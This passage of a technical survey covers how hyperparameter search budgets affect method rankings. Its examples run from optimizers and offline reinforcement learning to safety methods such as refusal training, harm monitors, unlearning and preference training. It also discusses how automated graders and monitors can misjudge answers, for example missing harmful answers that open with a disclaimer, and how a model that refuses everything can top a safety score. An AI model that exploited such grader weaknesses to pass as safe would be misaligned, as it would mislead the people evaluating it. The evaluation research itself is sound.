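Because Qin and colleagues had tuned some algorithms more than others, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also ran their own experiments with equal search budgets. They compared behavioural cloning with CQL and TD3+BC on simulations of energy management, stock trading and industrial control. For each configuration they averaged three random seeds and 100 test runs. Behavioural cloning was again competitive when only a few policies could be run. Their plots shade one standard deviation, which has the same limitation as the shading in *Show Your Work*. They also warn that the best of several policies is a poor measure when a bad policy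 could do serious harm during testing, for example in healthcare or autonomous driving.

Counting policies assumes that each test gives a reliable score. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead counts evaluation episodes, which are single runs of a policy. It repeatedly samples a random group of trained policies and simulates a tuner that chooses which one to run next. The tuner favours policies that have done well or that it has rarely tried. If results are noisy, it needs several episodes to identify a good policy, and these use up the budget.

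A larger study, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), ran 200 trials for each algorithm on each dataset. On tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the force on a joint, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to approach its order at 200 trials. On tasks with a limited set of actions, the ranking came close to its final order within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores continued to improve.

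Rankings can change even after tuning curves flatten, because small improvements can reorder methods with similar scores. The study still recommends 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. Its confidence intervals measure variation across datasets and don't show how reliable the ranking is on any one of them. The ranking at 200 trials is an imperfect standard, since a longer search might change it again.

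### A ranking of optimizers that held

An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same learning rate for all weights, while Adam adapts the step size for each weight. New optimizers usually have their own hyperparameters, so researchers who compare them must decide how much to tune each one.

In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019), Prabhu Teja S, Mai and colleagues compared versions of Adam and SGD on nine tasks, including image classification, text prediction and sentiment analysis. They used random search and used V to calculate the expected best score at each budget. They tuned several hyperparameters for some versions, but for others they tuned only the learning rate and kept standard values for the rest.

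At every budget, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to give the best result on a randomly chosen task. The main versions of SGD were about 20% worse on average at small budgets and about 10% worse at large ones, where their curves had flattened, so a longer search seemed unlikely to close the gap. Tuning all of Adam's hyperparameters gave worse results than tuning only the learning rate at small budgets, but the gap narrowed to 2–3% as the budget grew. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues repeated the analysis with computing time as the budget and found almost the same pattern.

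The version of Adam with more hyperparameters includes the simpler version as a special case, so it would never do worse with a perfect search. It does worse at small budgets because its larger space is harder to search. On the classification tasks, tuning fewer hyperparameters was better on average up to 16 trials for both Adam and SGD. After that, tuning more of them was better on some tasks. For a sentiment classifier, the simpler version of Adam had about an 80% chance of giving the best result at small budgets, but tuning the other hyperparameters became worthwhile after about 50 trials.

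The average ranking held even though rankings on individual tasks reversed. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues also plotted the quartiles of the simulated searches, which show the risk of an unlucky search. On classification tasks, the worst quarter of searches over all of Adam's hyperparameters stayed far below those that tuned only the learning rate, even at the largest budgets.

A user with an unfamiliar task might need more trials than the curves suggest, because the researchers chose the search spaces using most of the tasks in the final comparison. They ran a preliminary search, kept the configurations that came within 20% of the best result on each task, and fitted one distribution per hyperparameter to all of these configurations. This preliminary search didn't count towards the budget.

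### Smaller gains for new language-model optimizers

Most developers pretrain language models with AdamW, a variant of Adam, although many papers have claimed that newer optimizers are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that AdamW was less well tuned than the new optimizers in these comparisons. They found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied training recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model. Poor tuning of AdamW could therefore explain a claimed gain of that size.

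They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers by changing one hyperparameter at a time. They tried every value on a list, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until nothing improved. In one example, adjusting the batch size and the length of the learning-rate warm-up lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263.

After this tuning, several new optimizers were still faster than AdamW, but none by more than about 1.4 times. The advantage fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. The order among the new optimizers was less stable than their lead over AdamW. Doubling SOAP's best learning rate removed its advantage over Mars.

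The fall to 1.1 at the largest size is less certain than the results for smaller models. Wen and colleagues predicted good settings for each optimizer at that size from the smaller models, and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. If the prediction was less accurate for the other optimizers, part of the decline could come from poorer tuning. The speedups also have no confidence intervals.

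This experiment doesn't produce a tuning curve, because each choice of configuration depended on earlier results. It compares lightly tuned and carefully tuned versions of AdamW but doesn't show how the ranking changes between them.

Careful tuning didn't settle every disagreement either. In a study from the same period, Semenov and colleagues found that Mars and AdEMAMix outperformed Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues found Muon clearly ahead of Mars. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the much smaller batches in Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned experiments. For larger models, they also cite their own more extensive learning-rate tuning.

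### An early lead from a narrow search space

Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) plotted tuning curves for recent optimizers in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*. They used AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how long an optimizer takes to reach a target score on nine tasks, including translation, speech recognition and language modelling. They ran 100 configurations of each of four optimizers on all nine tasks. A configuration's score on a task was the time limit divided by the time it needed to reach the target, so higher is better.

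The expected best score for each budget was estimated by drawing 500 random subsets of that size from the 100 configurations and averaging their best scores. No configuration appeared twice in a subset, so the average approximates U. DiLoCo, which combines an inner and an outer optimizer, had the highest expected score for budgets of up to five configurations. NAdamW (another variant of Adam) and Muon scored higher than DiLoCo at larger budgets.

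The next table shows why. A configuration counts as a failure if its average score over the nine tasks is 0.20 or less. For DiLoCo, the learning rate is the inner optimizer's.

| Optimizer | Range of learning rates | Failures | Best score, one configuration for all tasks | Best score, one configuration per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 0.0003 to 0.001 | 1% | 0.786 | 1.279 |
| NAdamW | 0.00001 to 0.005 | 70% | 0.989 | 1.509 |
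| Muon | 0.00001 to 0.01 | 71% | 0.927 | 1.973 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.00001 to 0.1 | 85% | 0.583 | 1.403 |

Almost any DiLoCo configuration gives a usable result, while about 16% of sets of five NAdamW configurations contain only failures. With 100 configurations, NAdamW is best if the user needs a single configuration for all tasks, and Muon is best if the user can choose a different one for each task.

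Kasimbeg and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo is the most robust of the four optimizers, but DiLoCo's narrow search space could also explain its low failure rate. The highest learning rate in its range is only about three times the lowest, compared with 500 times for NAdamW and 1,000 times for Muon. The researchers had already excluded most of the values that might fail, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the optimizer from that of this earlier knowledge. A wider range for DiLoCo might remove its early lead.

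The scores have other sources of error. When a run missed the target within the time limit, the researchers extended its learning curve with a fitted formula and accepted projected times of up to twice the limit. The best scores also have selection bias, which is probably larger when a different configuration wins on each task. The researchers report no confidence intervals for the tuning curves, so the crossing after five configurations is approximate.

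### Which rankings change

Methods that led at small budgets were mostly those that rarely gave a very bad result, such as logistic regression, behavioural cloning and DiLoCo with its narrow search space. They lost their lead at larger budgets when a rival's best configurations were better, although more of its configurations were bad. Adam with one tuned hyperparameter was easy to tune and close to the best at large budgets, so on average no rival overtook it. DeBERTaV3 also reached high accuracy early and stayed ahead of DeBERTa.

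How often rankings reverse is hard to estimate from these experiments. Dodge and colleagues chose their examples to demonstrate a new method of reporting, and Kurenkov and Kolesnikov set out to show that the budget matters. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues took most of their tasks from an existing benchmark, so their selection is less likely to favour reversals, and the overall leader in their study didn't change. Among the studies with tuning curves, only the comparison of the two DeBERTa models reports how far a method's curve on a single task might be from the true one. Some of the other reported crossings could therefore disappear if the search were repeated.

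The budget at which two methods cross on one task is also weak evidence of where they will cross on another. CQL led PLAS at every budget that both reached in the Hopper table, but PLAS overtook it on Walker-2d. Good hyperparameter settings vary between tasks too. In the AlgoPerf experiments, the best 5% of NAdamW's learning rates for one speech recognition network barely overlapped with the best 5% for another, although both networks learned from the same dataset. None of these studies compared safety methods, so their crossing budgets may not apply to them.

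## What to maximise when the method is a safety method

A tuning curve needs one score per trial, and for classifiers and optimizers the choice is usually obvious. A safety method has at least two scores, because it should make a model refuse harmful requests and leave the model useful for everything else. Researchers often measure refusal by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

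A search that minimises only the attack success rate can select a model that refuses every request. No other configuration can beat that model's attack success rate of zero, so the tuning curve would reach a perfect score even though the model is useless.

The same problem affects monitors, which try to detect harmful answers. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) compares four monitors that predict whether a language model's answer will be offensive. On Llama 2 7B, one monitor flagged every unsafe answer but also more than 99% of the safe ones. The paper's own two monitors caught 96% and 98% of the unsafe answers and passed 84% and 75% of the safe ones, respectively. Ranking monitors only by the share of unsafe answers caught would put the first one on top, even though it barely separates safe answers from unsafe ones.

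A researcher can combine the safety and usefulness scores into a weighted sum, maximise safety among the configurations that are useful enough, or plot the whole trade-off. Each choice produces a different curve from the same trials.

### Adding the scores together

A weighted sum gives each trial a single number, so the estimators and confidence bands for tuning curves apply unchanged. Karnik and Bansal used an unweighted sum to choose settings for a second tool, which steers a model away from offensive answers as it generates text. They added together the share of inoffensive answers, the similarity between prompt and answer, and a measure of how little the answer repeats itself.

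These three scores have no common unit, so the choice of weights can decide the winner. On Ministral 8B, one variant of the tool had a safety rate of 0.694 and the other 0.665, but the variant with the lower rate had the higher sum, 1.61 against 1.53. The safety rates varied so much between training runs that neither variant is clearly safer. Equal weights also don't rule out the extremes. If safety and usefulness both run from 0 to 1, a model that refuses everything and one that answers everything both total 1.

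Some safety methods also have a weight inside their training objective. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning that minimises the loss on a customer's task plus $\rho$ times a safety loss. A search can draw $\rho$ at random like any other hyperparameter. But the weights in the selection score define a good result, so researchers should fix them before the search and use the same ones for every method.

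Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate the weight $\lambda$ from a limit on average harm. They score each answer by its helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times its harmfulness. Average harm never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a binary search can find the smallest $\lambda$ that keeps it within the limit. They tested this by having a model write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Average harm exceeded the limit when $\lambda$ was smaller than this value, and helpfulness fell unnecessarily when it was larger.

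The equivalence between a limit and a weight holds because Chittepu and colleagues optimise over every possible distribution of answers. It can fail for a finite list of trials. Suppose three configurations have these scores:

| Configuration | Safety | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Q | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| R | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Q is the safest configuration with a usefulness of at least 0.65, but no weighting of safety and usefulness gives it the highest score. Q beats P only if safety has more than 57% of the weight, and beats R only if safety has less than 33%.

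### The safest configuration that is useful enough

A minimum usefulness is easier to explain to a user than a weight. A team might accept only configurations whose model answers at least 90% of harmless requests, then choose the one with the best safety score. If a random trial is acceptable with probability $p$, then $n$ independent trials find at least one acceptable configuration with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. When 10% of configurations are acceptable, five trials find one 41% of the time and ten trials 65% of the time.

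The full curve also depends on how safe the acceptable configurations are. Let $G(y)$ be the share of them with a safety score of at most $y$. A trial fails to beat $y$ if it is unacceptable, or if it is acceptable but scores $y$ or less. The probability that none of $n$ trials gives an acceptable configuration with a score above $y$ is therefore

$$\left(1-p+p\,G(y)\right)^n$$

The plot should include failed searches. One option is to give them a fallback score based on what the user would do instead, such as deploying the model without the defence.

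Suppose a model's safety score is the share of attacks it resists, and the undefended model scores 0.50. Half of method C's configurations are acceptable, and their scores are uniformly distributed between 0.70 and 0.80. Only a tenth of method D's configurations are acceptable, but their scores are uniformly distributed between 0.80 and 0.90.

| Trials $n$ | C: searches that succeed | C: expected best | D: searches that succeed | D: expected best |
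|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.625 | 10% | 0.535 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.761 | 41% | 0.645 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.782 | 65% | 0.733 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 0.790 | 88% | 0.821 |

With a fallback of 0.50, the share of attacks the undefended model resists, method D leads from 16 trials. If the undefended model resisted 70% of attacks, D would lead from six trials. If failed searches were left out, D would lead from the first trial, even though 90% of its one-trial searches find nothing usable.

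The researcher can plot the median curve without a fallback score if she assumes that failure is worse than any acceptable result. The curve begins at the first budget where more than half of searches succeed. For method D that is seven trials, and D leads from there. Since the curves can cross at 6, 7 or 16 trials depending on how she treats failures, she should plot the success rate next to the safety curve and state the fallback score.

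The success rate $p$ is uncertain. If 5 of 50 trials are acceptable, a 95% confidence interval for $p$ runs from about 3% to 22%, so the chance that at least one of ten trials is acceptable could be anywhere from 29% to 91%. The rest of the constrained curve depends on the safety scores of just five configurations.

Errors in measuring usefulness also cause searches to accept configurations that fall below the usefulness minimum. Suppose the minimum is answering 90% of harmless requests. A model whose true rate is 85% will answer at least 90 out of 100 test requests about 10% of the time. If a search tries 20 such configurations, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one that appears to meet the minimum.

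### A frontier for each budget

When users disagree about the minimum usefulness, a researcher can repeat the calculation for every possible minimum and plot expected safety against it, with a separate line for each budget, such as 1, 5 and 20 trials. Each line is a version of the Pareto frontier for a limited budget. The Pareto frontier is the set of configurations for which no alternative is better on one score without being worse on the other. Plotting these lines requires no new training runs, but few trials may meet the highest minimums, so the estimates there are the least certain.

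The frontiers of two methods can cross, and then the better method depends on both the search budget and the minimum usefulness required. Comparing the methods at only one minimum would miss this.

The measure of usefulness also affects how much of a trade-off appears. Yi and colleagues reported safety and task accuracy for six ways of fine-tuning a model, with harmful examples making up 5% to 25% of the training data. The share of harmful prompts that got unsafe answers ranged from 3.1% to 54.1%, but accuracy at judging the sentiment of sentences stayed between 92.5% and 94.5%, so a minimum accuracy of 92% would have excluded nothing. A test of whether the fine-tuned models refuse harmless questions that merely sound dangerous might show a much larger trade-off, because sentiment accuracy doesn't measure those refusals.

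### A curve that improves when nothing does

Even with the right score, a tuning curve can show progress that isn't real. Suppose a team tries 50 configurations that all have a true attack success rate of 10%, and tests each one on 100 independently drawn harmful prompts. Luck alone gives the measured rates a standard deviation of about three percentage points, and the team keeps the configuration with the lowest measured rate.

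| Trials $n$ | Expected lowest measured rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 10% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 10% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 10% |
| 50 | 3.9% | 10% |

The curve seems to show that tuning cut successful attacks by more than half. The apparent drop is selection bias, which grows with the budget. A confidence band wouldn't reveal the bias, because it would correctly surround the curve of measured rates. Testing each configuration on 1,000 prompts would reduce the bias but not remove it, and the best of 50 would still appear to have an attack success rate of about 8%.

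The bias is smaller when configurations really differ. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for bell-shaped scores. If true scores have a standard deviation of $s$ and measurement errors a standard deviation of $e$, the best of $n$ is overstated on average by

$$\kappa_n \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

where $\kappa_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, about 2.25 for 50 trials. With an error of three points, the bias is about 6.7 points if all configurations are equally good, 4.8 if their true rates vary by three points, and 3.0 if they vary by six. The exact bias in the example is 6.1 points because counts out of 100 aren't quite bell-shaped. If every configuration faces the same prompts, $e$ includes only the errors that differ between configurations, since a shared error doesn't affect which one wins.

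Hu and Tang measured the bias in small language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better. When the models used 16 questions to choose between versions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 held-out ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The models reused the same questions in every round, so these numbers don't carry over directly to random search.

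A secret test set has the same problem if researchers use it to pick the winner. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) shows that when language models on a public ranking are closely matched, the upward bias in the leader's score shrinks with the square root of the number of test tasks, so halving the bias takes four times as many tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the paper estimates that the two tied leaders' score was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

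### Scoring the winners on held-out prompts

Scoring a single winning configuration on fresh test data removes selection bias from its score. To remove the bias from the whole curve, researchers can order the trials by validation score and apply the weights of the unbiased estimator U to their test scores. The result is the average test score of the configurations that searches of $n$ trials would have chosen.

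Suppose the four configurations from the earlier search, which had validation scores of 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, have test scores of 0.52, 0.61, 0.72 and 0.70.

| Trials $n$ | Validation curve | Held-out curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.638 |
| 2 | 0.733 | 0.692 |
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.705 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.700 |

For two trials, the held-out value is $\frac{1}{6}(0.61) + \frac{2}{6}(0.72) + \frac{3}{6}(0.70) = 0.692$. In the attack-rate example, the held-out curve would average 10% at every budget.

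This calculation requires test scores for all $B$ trials, so it adds testing but no training. The researcher mustn't use those scores to choose a configuration. Ties are common when many configurations reach an attack success rate of zero, and she can give each tied trial the group's average test score. If there is a minimum usefulness, trials below it rank last and get the fallback score. She should also measure the winners' usefulness on new requests, because some will have met the minimum by luck.

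Unlike the validation curve, a held-out curve can fall. The fall in the table could easily be chance. A real decline is possible if some poor configurations have erratic validation scores, because a longer search is more likely to find one that scores well by chance. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call it overtuning when a search replaces its current choice with one that has a better validation score but a worse test score than an earlier choice. An optimistic validation score is a different problem, and it does no harm if the search still picks the right configuration.

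A reanalysis of seven published collections of searches left out the roughly 38% of runs in which tuning hardly improved the test score. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, while in about 10% the final choice was no better than the first configuration tried. In a closer analysis of 14,400 random searches, the likelihood of overtuning rose as the search went on and then levelled off. Larger datasets and repeated validation splits reduced overtuning. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) notes that overtuning may become visible only after a large number of configurations, so a short search can't rule it out.

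The held-out curve has a precedent in Ng's 1997 work, which Schneider and colleagues describe. Ng estimated the true error of the best of $n$ models for different values of $n$ to find how many models a researcher could consider before the choice began to overfit the validation data. His method worked well on noisy data but was too conservative when noise was low.

One small test set removes the average bias but leaves a large random error. When Hu and Tang measured improvement on 64 unused questions, single estimates were still off by about six points. Averaging over several splits of the data can reduce the part of this error that comes from the choice of split. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for 11 language models on mathematics and law questions, and used ten splits to estimate how well the prompts from each tuning budget would do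 on fresh questions.

The winning prompts scored an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points above Zhang and colleagues' reference values on the questions used to choose them. Selection bias may not explain most of this gap, because the reference values average over all shortlisted prompts with nearly equal weights (two prompts ten points apart in accuracy get weights that differ by only about 10%). The winners also beat the reference on average on held-out questions. Their scores dropped by 0.7 to 0.9 points from the original questions to the held-out ones, which is a better estimate of the bias in this experiment.

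### Attacks of a different kind

Testing on fresh prompts of the same kind corrects for luck, but it doesn't reveal whether a defence works only against the attacks used to tune it. In Yi and colleagues' experiments, when 5% of the customer's data was harmful, a defence that adds safety examples to the training data had the lowest share of unsafe answers, at 3.1%, and SafeGrad had 3.3%. When 25% of the data was harmful, the first defence's share rose to 37.5% and SafeGrad's to 4.2%. A team that tuned and tested only at 5% would have had no reason to prefer SafeGrad, however many test prompts it used.

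Researchers can check whether tuning is fitting a defence to known attacks by plotting two held-out curves, one for new prompts of the kind used in tuning and one for a different kind of attack. Both curves rank configurations by the same validation scores, so they describe the same chosen configurations. If the first curve keeps improving while the second stays flat or gets worse, further tuning is improving the defence only against the kind of attack it was tuned on.

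Karnik and Bansal chose their steering settings on the test portion of BeaverTails, a collection of harmful prompts and answers. They evaluated the tool on that same test set and on two datasets they hadn't used for tuning. One of those two contains jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Their steering results are averages over all three datasets, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement carries over to the other two.

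### Mistakes by automated graders

Most safety tests have too many answers for people to read, so another model grades them. More prompts reduce random errors but not the grader's systematic mistakes. Suppose one configuration has a true attack success rate of 10% and the grader flags 90% of its harmful answers, for a measured rate of 9%. Another has a true rate of 14%, but its harmful answers begin with a disclaimer and the grader flags only half of them, for a measured rate of 7%. The search will favour the more harmful configuration, and a larger test set makes this mistake more likely.

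Held-out prompts don't help if the same grader scores them. Karnik and Bansal used one classifier of offensive language both to train their steering tool and to measure its safety. In one of their examples, the tool replaced a violent continuation with an inoffensive but hardly useful passage about being in the shoes of a snowstorm. Scoring the test answers with a different grader, and having people check a sample of its scores, would be more likely to catch configurations that merely suit the first grader.

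A grader can also fail to separate safety from usefulness. When Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, the two ratings correlated at 0.73 across methods and values of $\lambda$. The correlation was only 0.13 when separate models graded helpfulness and harm. Changing $\lambda$ barely affected the scores GPT-4o-mini gave the selected answers, so a tuning curve for $\lambda$ would have looked almost flat.

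Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini mostly judged overall quality, and they recommend the separate graders for measuring the trade-off. A larger $\lambda$ may instead have raised the answers' scores under the separate graders more than it improved the answers themselves. Human ratings of answers sampled at each value of $\lambda$ could distinguish between these explanations.

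## Comparisons of safety methods under different tuning budgets

When a new safety method scores higher than an older one, the result can depend on the search budget. The tuning curves may cross, in which case the ranking really does change with the budget. The older method may be undertuned and catch up once researchers tune it as carefully as the new one. Or the searches may contain too few trials to show which method is better.

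Researchers have published large comparisons of methods for preference training, for removing knowledge from language models and for making image generators safe. These comparisons report the score of each method's best or only configuration and include no tuning curves. For preference training and knowledge removal, however, the published search grids and scores are detailed enough to work out part of a curve.

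Undertuned baselines are a familiar problem outside safety research. Dodge and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the language model RoBERTa outperformed its predecessor BERT partly because its developers had a larger budget for hyperparameter tuning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that unequal tuning can also distort comparisons in safe reinforcement learning, in which a policy must earn reward while keeping harm below a limit.

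The choice of baseline also matters, because a new safe algorithm should easily cause fewer safety violations than PPO, a standard algorithm with no safety constraint. The textbook recommends stronger baselines, such as a version of PPO that penalises violations or a simple rule-based safety controller.

### Preference training

Developers use preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, to make models more helpful and less harmful. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known method, and researchers have since proposed many variants that they say improve on it. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight of these methods after tuning each one.

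They divided the methods into two types. Pairwise methods train only on the gap between the scores of the better and the worse answer, while pointwise methods push the better answer's score up and the worse answer's score down separately. The losses of ORPO, which is pairwise, and ASFT, which is pointwise, show the difference:

$$\text{ORPO: } -\log\sigma(\beta r_w - \beta r_l) \qquad \text{ASFT: } -\log\sigma(\beta r_w) - \log\sigma(-\beta r_l)$$

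Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the log-odds that the model gives to the better and worse answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The hyperparameter $\beta$ scales the log-odds.

The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Each trial combined one value of $\beta$ with one learning rate. The table shows the number of trials, which we counted from the published grids, and the ArenaHard score of each method's chosen configuration. ArenaHard is a benchmark in which another language model judges the answers.

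| Method | Type | Values of $\beta$ | Learning rates | Trials | ArenaHard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 1 | 7 | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 6 | 4 | 24 | 20.9% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 6 | 3 | 18 | 19.1% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 6 | 3 | 18 | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 7 | 4 | 28 | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 6 | 4 | 24 | 15.2% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 9 | 4 | 36 | 15.1% |
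| ASFT | Pointwise | 6 | 4 | 24 | 13.5% |

All four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise methods. Only one of the 70 ways to choose four methods from eight picks the four with the best scores, so chance alone would produce this result with probability 1/70, or about 0.014. Gorbatovski and colleagues obtained the same probability on every measure they used for this model.

Unequal tuning can't explain the gap, because the pointwise methods had 112 trials in total and the pairwise methods had only 67. A longer search also produces more selection bias when the same benchmark is used to pick and score the winner, which would again favour the pointwise methods. SimPO had the highest ArenaHard score after the shortest search, but its search benefited from earlier work. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried only one learning rate for it and fixed another hyperparameter at the ratio SimPO's developers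 recommend.

The order among the pairwise methods is less certain because their ArenaHard scores lie within 2.5 percentage points of each other, and each has a margin of error of nearly two points. The comparison supports choosing a pairwise method for this model and data, but it doesn't establish which one is best.

### Changing the method or tuning it for longer

With ORPO and ASFT, it can be hard to tell whether an improvement comes from better tuning or a better method. In their original form, both methods learn from example answers and preferences in a single stage, without a $\beta$ parameter. Gorbatovski and colleagues first moved the example answers into a separate supervised fine-tuning stage, then added $\beta$.

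The first change, to a two-stage version, raised ORPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, from 14.8% to 24.1%. The gain came from the change to the method rather than a longer search, since the original version was tuned over 24 configurations and the two-stage version over only three learning rates. Two-stage ORPO's lead over DPO, which scored 23.4%, is within the margin of error, and DPO was ahead on ArenaHard by 17.5% to 15.3%.

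The second change is closer to what people usually mean by an undertuned baseline, since the original losses are the new ones with $\beta$ fixed at 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested it on a summarisation task with a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. Tuning $\beta$ raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points, to 90.2%, and ASFT's by 43.4 points, to 87.2%. ASFT was therefore about 39 points behind ORPO before tuning and three points behind afterwards. A comparison that left $\beta$ at 1 would have greatly exaggerated the difference between the two methods.

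The search range also mattered. ASFT's best $\beta$ on the summarisation task was 0.001, 50 times lower than the smallest value in its main grid. Gorbatovski and colleagues found it because they added smaller values for this task. Even with an equal number of trials, the comparison would have been unfair to ASFT if all of them had stayed in the original range.

After tuning, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6% on this task. The test used only 500 summaries, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points. More tuning trials wouldn't establish the order of these seven, because the test is too small to separate them.

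The gap between pairwise and pointwise methods also depended on the model. On instruction following, there was no clear difference for the 3-billion-parameter model, while Mistral 7B showed the same separation as Llama 3.1 8B. On mathematics, the two types overlapped for Qwen2.5 7B, but for Qwen2.5 14B every pairwise method among the eight was ahead of the pointwise ones. DPO had the highest average at both Qwen2.5 sizes, although its grid of 24 combinations was the smallest. SimPO had an extra hyperparameter and a grid of at least 264 combinations, but came last among the pairwise methods at both sizes.

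These experiments measured instruction following, summarisation and mathematics, but not how often a model answers harmful requests, so the ranking could be different for safety training. For example, a pairwise method might produce better summaries without producing safer refusals.

### A partial tuning curve for SimPO and ASFT

Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't publish the score of every configuration, so we can't plot the full tuning curves from their results. They did report that, with Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval 2, the three best configurations of every pairwise method had a higher average score than those of any pointwise method. That result and the weights of the unbiased estimator U are enough to compare SimPO and ASFT at some budgets. Our reanalysis below treats each published grid as the whole search space and assumes that a user runs its configurations in random order.

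SimPO has seven configurations. With a budget of five, the best of five different configurations must be one of the top three overall, and the weights are

$$\frac{15}{21} \text{ for the best}, \qquad \frac{5}{21} \text{ for the second}, \qquad \frac{1}{21} \text{ for the third}$$

These weights favour the higher scores, so SimPO's expected best score is at least the average of its top three.

ASFT has 24 configurations. With the same budget of five trials, its top three scores have weights of 20.8%, 17.2% and 14.1%, and lower scores share the remaining 47.9%. Because each of the top three has a weight below one third, ASFT's expected best score is at most the average of its top three. SimPO's top-three average is higher than ASFT's, so SimPO leads at five trials.

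The same argument applies to six and seven trials. After seven, a user has tried all of SimPO's configurations and keeps the best one, which scores higher than any ASFT configuration. The two curves therefore don't cross between 5 trials and the end of ASFT's grid at 24. The same is true when SimPO is compared with each of the other three pointwise methods, up to the end of that method's grid.

With one to four trials, whether the ranking reverses depends on SimPO's lower scores, which Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't publish. It could reverse if SimPO has several bad configurations. The calculation also treats the observed scores as exact, although retraining the same configurations could change them. It therefore rules out a reversal at larger budgets in these results, but not in every repetition of the experiment.

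### Removing knowledge from a model

Unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model forget particular information, such as private data or instructions for making a weapon, without damaging its other abilities. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. The model had to forget a tenth of the material in TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors.

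Each model received three scores from 0 to 1. Forgetting measures how little of the removed material the model can still produce. Privacy measures how closely the model resembles one that never saw the material, based on attacks that try to detect which texts were in the training data. Utility combines performance on the remaining material with the fluency of the model's answers. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any of them is low.

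Dorna and colleagues said they gave each method 27 trials to make the comparison fair. But the grids in their appendix contain 27 configurations for five of the methods, 24 for SimNPO, and 20 each for GradDiff and IdkNLL. The last column of the table leaves out privacy. We calculated five of the values in that column from the published forgetting and utility scores.

| Method | Trials in grid | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Without privacy |
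|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 24 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.485 |
| RMU | 27 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 27 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 27 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 20 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 27 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| IdkDPO | 27 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 20 | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

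SimNPO ranks first overall and GradDiff last. If the privacy score is excluded, GradDiff ranks first and SimNPO falls to sixth. GradDiff increases the model's error on the material to be forgotten while training it on the material to be kept. This removes nearly all of the material to be forgotten, but the model then behaves very differently from one that never learned it, which is why GradDiff's privacy score is close to zero.

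The ranking without privacy is hard to defend as final because it favors methods that forget more than they should. A model trained from the start without the unwanted material is the ideal result of unlearning, but we calculate that it would score only 0.47 when privacy is left out, far below GradDiff.

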